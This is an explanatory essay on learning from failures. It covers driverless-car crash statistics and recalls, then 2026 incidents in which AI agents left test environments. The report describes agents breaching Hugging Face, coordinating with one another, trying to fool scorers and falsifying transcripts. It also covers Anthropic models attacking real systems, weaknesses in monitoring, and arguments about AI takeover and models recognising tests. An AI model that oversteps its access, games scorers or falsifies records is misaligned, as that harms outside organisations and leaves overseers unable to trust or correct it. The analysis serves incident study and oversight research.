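Waymo cars have been involved in fatal crashes, although human drivers started the best-known ones. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police, as reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). At the early 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach 570 million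 miles around the end of 2027. It is likely to have good evidence about deaths only at that point, and only if its cars are about five times safer.

Whether the cars have improved with use is less clear than whether they are safer than people. An example on Waymo's website gives 34 airbag crashes in the first 71.1 million miles. The power-law exponent from there to 66 crashes in 220.6 million miles is

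b = ln(66/34) / ln(220.6/71.1) = 0.59

This improvement is somewhat faster than that of the western steamboats before 1852. The human benchmark hardly changed between the two counts, so easier streets are unlikely to be the reason, though changes in counting rules might explain part of it. The difference from the human benchmark in injury crashes, however, has barely changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an early study by Waymo researchers that found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The figure is now 82 percent, but Waymo has since changed how it calculates the benchmark, so the two figures are hard to compare.

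The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, but the newspaper analyzed federal data and found that the crash rate per mile was falling.

### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reviewed the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, then judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 percent of the remaining 736 to the police. IIHS reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 percent fewer than human drivers. Accounting only for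 chance, the reduction could be between about 59 and 75 percent. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results differed by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. Yet Waymo claims a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest among the cities with most of its miles. The two studies count different kinds of crash, but a gap this wide is a reason to look closely at Waymo's human benchmark. The injury crash rate it uses for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while its cars have similar rates in both cities.

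IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage but cannot show how often crashes happen.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for people driving recent models. Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims and 86 percent fewer property damage claims. The comparison accounts for old cars but not for drunk drivers, because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive.

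Waymo's cars also drive some of their miles without passengers, which slightly lowers the injury count. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

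The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

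The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms had made the cars brake for no reason. By the time the delay ended, the car could do almost nothing, and it hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and months earlier Uber had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car.

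The board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. Before resuming, it removed the one-second delay, turned Volvo's automatic emergency braking back on and returned to having two people in each car. Uber sold the self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in 2020.

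Three months before the crash, Uber announced its two-millionth test mile. Human drivers average one death about every 90 million miles. A single death can't establish a rate, but the investigation gave better evidence than the death count, finding several separate weaknesses, most of which Uber could have corrected without an accident.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was Waymo's main rival, and its driverless cars had driven roughly 5 million miles by October 2023. On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the standard response was to pull over. As the car did so, it dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

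In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles to install a fix that would keep a car where it was after such a collision. In the recall notice, it estimated that a similar accident might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If so, the chance of such an accident in its cars' first 5 million miles was 5 to 40 percent, and ordinary road testing would probably have missed the fault.

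The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, before the recall, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In its first meetings with officials, the company had not explained that the car had dragged the woman. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show the officials a video without explaining what it showed, but that a poor internet connection had often interrupted it. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility to regulators.

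Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it paid a penalty to NHTSA for incomplete crash reports and a criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the accident was not the only reason.

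One serious injury used up Cruise's whole failure budget, even though a human driver had caused the first collision. Crashes killed about 100 people a day on US roads in 2025, and Waymo has kept operating after three crashes with serious injuries or deaths. A company's failure budget depends on how much regulators and investors trust it, as well as on its failure rate. Cruise might have survived the accident if it had immediately told officials everything.

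### The recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recent troubles have hurt few people, but they show how hard it can be to correct a learned system. In autumn 2025 its cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, engineers had designed the software to avoid holding up buses, so a car would stop, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on. Waymo finished installing a fix that November. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the known violations came after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations for such violations since March 2026.

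Waymo's freeway failures also continued after a software update. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in late 2025. By June 2026 its cars had driven into closed construction zones at least 13 times, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports, and it had recalled 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

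The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then withdrew them from freeways everywhere. It filed two more recalls on 19 November and was still working on a fix for the closed-lane problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. Its safety comparison leaves out freeways, so good results over more than 200 million miles are little evidence of how the cars would behave around road workers at freeway speed.

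For boilers, the slowest part of learning from accidents was getting a known fix to thousands of owners. Waymo owns its fleet and can update it wirelessly. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that when an empty car drove into floodwater in April 2026, the company restricted the others the same day. The difficulty now is finding a fix that works in every similar situation, because a learned system may handle the cases engineers tested and still fail in one that looks much the same to a person.

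### What let the companies learn

Developers choose the limits within which their driverless cars operate. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, so early faults appeared in a small fleet on familiar streets. It can also stop using freeways and still provide more than half a million trips a week on other roads, a figure from Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

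Simulation exposes some faults without risk to anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, in about 6,000 runs in simulated traffic. It crashed about 4 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. However, the simulator gave the program the exact position of everything, so the test could not reveal mistakes in recognising objects, such as the ones in Tempe. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

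Regulators have also made failures harder to hide. California has required crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars since 2014, and NHTSA has done so nationally since 2021. Enforcement took longer. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could not write a ticket because there was no driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). Rules that California's DMV adopted in April 2026 let police cite the company and let the DMV restrict part of a service. In November, the DMV used that power to ban Waymo from freeways. The ban gives Waymo a strong reason to fix the fault and lets it stay in business while it does, whereas Cruise lost its permits altogether.

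A self-driving car can hurt only a few people at a time, and it can usually stop when something goes wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car in Santa Monica. The company said the Waymo had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child. The child had minor injuries, and federal investigators could examine a complete recording.

That protection weakens as fleets grow, because every car runs much the same software. On one day in May 2026, seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco area. Robotaxis in the city have also shut down together during a power cut, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. These shared faults have mostly blocked traffic so far, but one that made cars speed up or fail to detect pedestrians could injure many people before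 the company could stop the fleet.

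## What AI incidents have taught developers so far

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running commands or searching websites. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. No injuries are known, and the best-documented cases happened during tests of the models. These incidents offer an early look at how developers handle each step of the learning loop while failures still do little harm.

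### Counting incidents

Manifold Security, which works on the security of AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the ledger had 59 entries by 30 October, covering July 2025 to September 2026. Companies disclosed incidents a median of 70 days after the agent's first action. They fully explained the root cause in only 24 percent of cases and gave the exact model and version in 12 percent, leaving gaps like those Marten found in newspaper reports of boiler explosions.

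We can't calculate a failure rate from these 59 incidents, partly because the list is incomplete. By late October OpenAI alone had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One incident can involve several organisations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but many of these cases have probably never become public. Broader catalogues such as the AI Incident Database draw largely on news reports, so they can grow because journalists have become more interested in AI, even if the systems fail no more often.

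The count also depends on what qualifies as one incident. Anthropic's assessment of its own cases lists four incidents, but one of them consisted of four runs of the same test against the same target, so there were seven runs in all.

Exposure is usually unknown, but Anthropic has published some figures. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. After finding a fourth incident in August, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four, or one run in 69 million. The rates differ almost 3,000-fold because the larger set includes much work unrelated to hacking. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed possible signs of internet access.

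The wider search found all four known incidents, but this is a weak test of its reliability. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. If Anthropic repeated the search every few months with the same definitions, it could start to plot a reliability growth curve, which no AI developer seems to have published for its agents.

### The Hugging Face breach

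Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software with a known flaw. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards used in its products and relied on a closed test environment to contain the models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence.

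| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a message for other agents on a shared internal server | None recorded |
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet through that server | An internal team saw some of this activity at around this time |
| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test | Staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop |
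| 5 July | After the server failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the attack |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm led staff to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests |

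The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also used accounts at other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models four days later.

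Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI's staff had seen part of the problem three times before the breach. After the July server failure, staff repaired the flaw they had found, but the managers responsible for incident response did not realise how important the agents' messages to one another were. Agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed. The Comet airliner also went back into service before anyone knew what was wrong with it.

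OpenAI then invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others.

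### Finding the cause

OpenAI and METR give different accounts of what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that they were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The fix depends on which account is right, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have stopped agents that were studying the scorer.

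Both organisations trace the behaviour to tasks that the agents could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and at least some of those were impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work for longer were also more likely to join in.

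Training had made the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, and OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents that cheated or tampered with the computers they were running on. In one of the training runs behind the prototype, tampering became more common as training went on. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed the records after the breach.

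OpenAI's fixes include stricter limits on network access, stronger isolation of each test, changes to training, and automatic monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. Serious alarms now reach staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff who responded on 27 June would probably have stopped the test. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though this was a favourable check because the engineers already knew what they were looking for.

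### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. AI companies did better here than the airlines did in 1974, when United's warning about a near miss never reached TWA. But Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply to his questions suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

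| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, and stopped when it concluded that they were real |
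| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the partner's test environment left the connection open. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July went unnoticed for about three months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and was discovered in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR.

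Anthropic first blamed the incidents mostly on faulty operations. The models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the company took this at face value. It has since withdrawn that explanation. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

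AI developers have an advantage at this step of the loop because they can rerun an incident with one detail changed, which investigators of boiler and aircraft accidents could not do. Even so, Anthropic did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The best clue comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, but not that they caused these four incidents.

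Anthropic had known about flawed training tasks for months. In February it discarded three days of training for another model, Mythos Preview, after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair. But human reviewers dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms, so some bad tasks stayed in use. Also in April, Anthropic began a separate, company-wide effort to strengthen its security, which it concedes overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

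After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks. It installed software that blocks an agent's attempt to leave a test, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check before each test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and tell the model which systems are off limits. The last two rules address conditions that contributed to the incidents.

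In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. One kind of monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would still have missed the original incident. The monitor is itself an AI model, and Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the incident as a simulation. Butler and Finelli's warning about separately written programs also applies here, since a second check adds little if it fails on the same inputs as the first.

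### Government systems

Some incidents involved public bodies. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). No patient records were found among the files.

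On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys meant for software developers and used them to collect Department of Education data, which turned out to be public. Other agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

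These cases did little damage, but they are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial hacking test, because collecting information from websites is an ordinary job for an agent.

### Whether the fixes held

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training of the research prototype and the models derived from it. On 20 September an agent again reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. This time another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access. OpenAI's technical report had described tighter controls to prevent this less than four weeks earlier, but the company was still installing some of them, so they may not yet have covered every system.

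OpenAI responded much more quickly this time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted training on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause would have begun on the day of the incident. But Condon reported that OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, a few hours after the disclosure about government websites. If OpenAI's dates are right, it paused within a day, whereas in July nine days passed between the start of the breach and the end of the tests. OpenAI also told Condon's news agency, the Associated Press, that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops and other problems emerge.

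During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own test environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It says the agents found no easy way to escape without its monitors detecting them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a new approach that includes offline environments for training and testing.

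Deliberate attacks of this kind can find faults without an accident, as tests in the Comet's water tank did. They also showed that fixes made outside the company could be slow to reach users. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Its developers had corrected the code in February but had not realised that the error was a security risk and had not issued a new version, so most users did not get the correction until OpenAI reported the danger months later.

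Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring from the inside and found weaknesses that could have let agents avoid detection. OpenAI told them it had corrected those that affected its production safeguards, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that all the repairs work. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups had not verified the corrections.

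### Who investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes in the United States whether or not the manufacturer wants it to, but METR could investigate OpenAI only by invitation. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the range of dates they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its fixes.

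METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It needed the models because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, but it called the AI agents that did much of the reading "often-unreliable". METR also found that the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

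The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. METR acknowledged that this affected some of its decisions during drafting, but stood by its conclusions. METR depends on the companies it investigates for access. Inspectors under the American steamboat law of 1838 were in a worse position, because the steamboat owners paid their fees.

The terms for outside evaluations vary a good deal. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. The test was a pilot for embedded evaluation, the industry's term for outside researchers working inside a company, and the researchers expected later rounds to be more open. Companies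 worry that such researchers could take secrets to competitors.

Anthropic has since given METR eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, and the two can agree to extend this. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. According to The Decoder, METR now argues that independent investigators should also ask whether specific training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The Comet inquiry, whose main finding has lasted, took most of a year.

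### What the law requires

California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the law's categories cover only incidents that killed or injured someone or caused harm from a catastrophic risk. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour and requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is therefore unclear whether the law covers the Hugging Face breach.

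New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines such incidents mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure.

These definitions could leave out the failures that developers can learn from with the least harm. Britain's Boiler Explosions Act, NASA's reporting system for pilots and the American crash-reporting rules for driverless cars all cover events that hurt nobody. A similar AI law would require a report whenever an AI agent entered an outside system without permission. It would also need figures on how much agents are used, which US federal regulators still don't collect for driverless cars.

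Staged release, which AI developers copied from drug trials, would have done little to prevent the best-documented incidents. It limits how many customers encounter a new model's faults, but these agents caused damage during tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Drug companies closely watch the first people to take a new drug, but OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests with fewer safeguards than they give their customers. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

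### Cheap failures and slow detection

These failures did very little harm by the standards of boilers, aircraft or medicines. No one died, and OpenAI and Anthropic got detailed records, changed their training and monitoring within weeks, and published enough for other developers to look for the same faults. That is a better start than Cutter or de Havilland had, because their failures killed people. In Anthropic's cases, the models also kept to their assigned tasks, and the company found no attempt to evade oversight.

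Developers were weakest at noticing problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another problem that went unnoticed for months, in which filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

| Failure | Time until the developer recognised or corrected it |
|---|---|
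| Anthropic's missing filters | about 11 months |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 incident, January 2026 | about 7 months |
| Earliest of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July | about 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's research model reaches the internet, September | within a day, on OpenAI's dates |

Developers seem to be detecting failures sooner, probably in part because monitoring has improved. But a recent failure can appear in such a table only if someone noticed it quickly. If an agent broke into a system in September 2026 and its developer takes seven months to find out, the incident can't be included until April 2027. The same trend could therefore appear even if detection had not improved at all.

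Repeated failures with the same causes are harder to excuse. Unsolvable tasks and unintended internet access contributed to incidents at both companies, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet in May, July and September. OpenAI corrected each flaw it found, but until the summer it did not correct the training that had rewarded agents for looking for more flaws. Boiler owners also had repeated failures when they replaced a burst boiler with another of the same design.

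The limited damage is also only weak evidence that the controls worked. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems, and an intruder intent on harm could have done far more with it. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that airlines improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious. OpenAI's response to its warnings fits this pattern. Its staff let the test continue after the alarm in June, when no outside company had yet reported harm, but rebuilt their controls after the breach in July, once a company had reported harm.

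## Whether advanced AI would allow a comparable budget

Boilers, airliners and medicines could fail many times before becoming reliable because each failure left plenty of people able to investigate it and change the design. In the AI incidents of 2026, developers could likewise stop the agents, read the records and retrain the models. Some researchers argue that sufficiently capable AI would not allow a comparable budget of failures, because a single failure could leave nobody able to correct it. Other researchers dispute nearly all of the argument's premises.

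### Failures that nobody could correct

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because there would be no chance to learn from the error.

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed reasons to expect disaster from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", which is the first time anyone runs a system that could cause an unrecoverable failure if it were misaligned. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked.

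*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) takes its examples from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the physics and could test the probe on Earth, but no test had reproduced 11 months in space.

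The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new battery software in November 1982. They had made the lander's software replaceable so that they could fix mistakes, but this update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction.

Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days to cross it, enough time to bring up troops. The Germans broke through there in 1940, and France fell before it could use any lessons its soldiers learned from individual battles.

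These cases show that careful people can fail at something they get to try only once, but not how often they do. Germany also had only one try at the Ardennes, and succeeded. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that sipping from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water could be poisoned. Nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. A single try is therefore alarming only if there is a fair chance of failing. Yudkowsky thinks failure is very likely because AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes. He compares these developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but did not know why.

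Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a critical try. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could gain enough power to kill or disempower everyone.

| Source of the danger | What would have to happen | Carlsmith's view of preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over by itself | That AI tries | Achievable if the rest of the world stays strong enough, and worth working towards |
| Several AIs could take over by coordinating | All of them try together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
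| Many AIs could take over without coordinating, by seeking power at about the same time | Their attempts fall close together | Harder still, because cutting off communication between AIs would not stop it |
| Many AIs could take over without coordinating, over a long period | Their attempts add up faster than people can correct them | Easier than when the attempts fall close together, because people have time to respond |

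A war or a natural disaster, for example, could give many AI systems the same opportunity at once, even if they had never communicated.

Yudkowsky replies that a plan to have AIs restrain one another is part of the single try, because if the AIs cooperate against people instead, nobody will be left to design a better plan. He also expects superintelligent systems to be good enough at bargaining to reach a deal that leaves people out. But developers and governments can still use Carlsmith's distinctions before they know how to make an AI trustworthy. They can keep any one system from having enough power to make its failure unrecoverable, much as early genetic engineers used weakened bacteria.

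### What weaker systems can teach

Developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that any method they develop this way must then work on AI that could, under conditions no safe experiment could reproduce. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A thief would return the ten dollars because stealing it would not be worth the trouble.

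He also expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems, including an AI's ability to hide its misbehaviour from its developers. In his 2022 list, he supposed that about half of the other alignment problems appear before this one and half after. Developers would then first encounter the later half in systems that could already hide them.

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a first critical try but expects people to learn a great deal before it. Researchers can deliberately produce small versions of the feared failures, including deception, and test remedies on them. If they learn to prevent deception, they can see the problems it would have hidden. He also doubts that alignment methods will ever have to work across one enormous jump in capability, because developers can keep training their systems as capabilities gradually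 increase.

Christiano concedes, though, that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, and that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. They may therefore have no pressing need to solve it until it is too late. Unlike a burst boiler, an AI that deceives its developer could keep earning money.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a similar view in his comments on Yudkowsky's post. He expects some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at each new level of capability. That chance depends on how much time people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the next ones. He thinks forecasts of the risk that leave out this preparation will be substantially worse.

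Carlsmith's example of success on a first try is the moon landing, which NASA achieved by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within ten miles of the surface and came back. That left only the final descent, the landing and the take-off to do for the first time, and the moon's gravity would be the same for both missions. A rehearsal with an AI would be less informative, because the AI might behave differently once it had a real chance to take over.

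Yudkowsky argues that people will not learn enough from experiments on weaker AI, but denies ever claiming that they will learn nothing. Several commenters on his post replied that the disagreement is then about how much people will learn, which historical examples cannot settle.

A made-up example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a very capable system would have 20 hidden faults, each with an independent 10 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable failure. If developers removed none of them, the chance of such a failure would be 88 percent. If experiments on weaker systems let them remove ten, it would be 65 percent. Experiments that let them remove 18 would have taught them a great deal, but would still leave a 19 percent chance.

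### Systems that recognise a test

Tests of weaker systems are also less informative if the systems can tell that they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the study's human judges. Both people and models did better on transcripts of AI agents at work.

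*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models can often recognise tests. Its software compares transcripts from the safety tests that developers currently use with transcripts from real use. It also measures how recognisable each test is, so developers can find the tests that most need to be more realistic.

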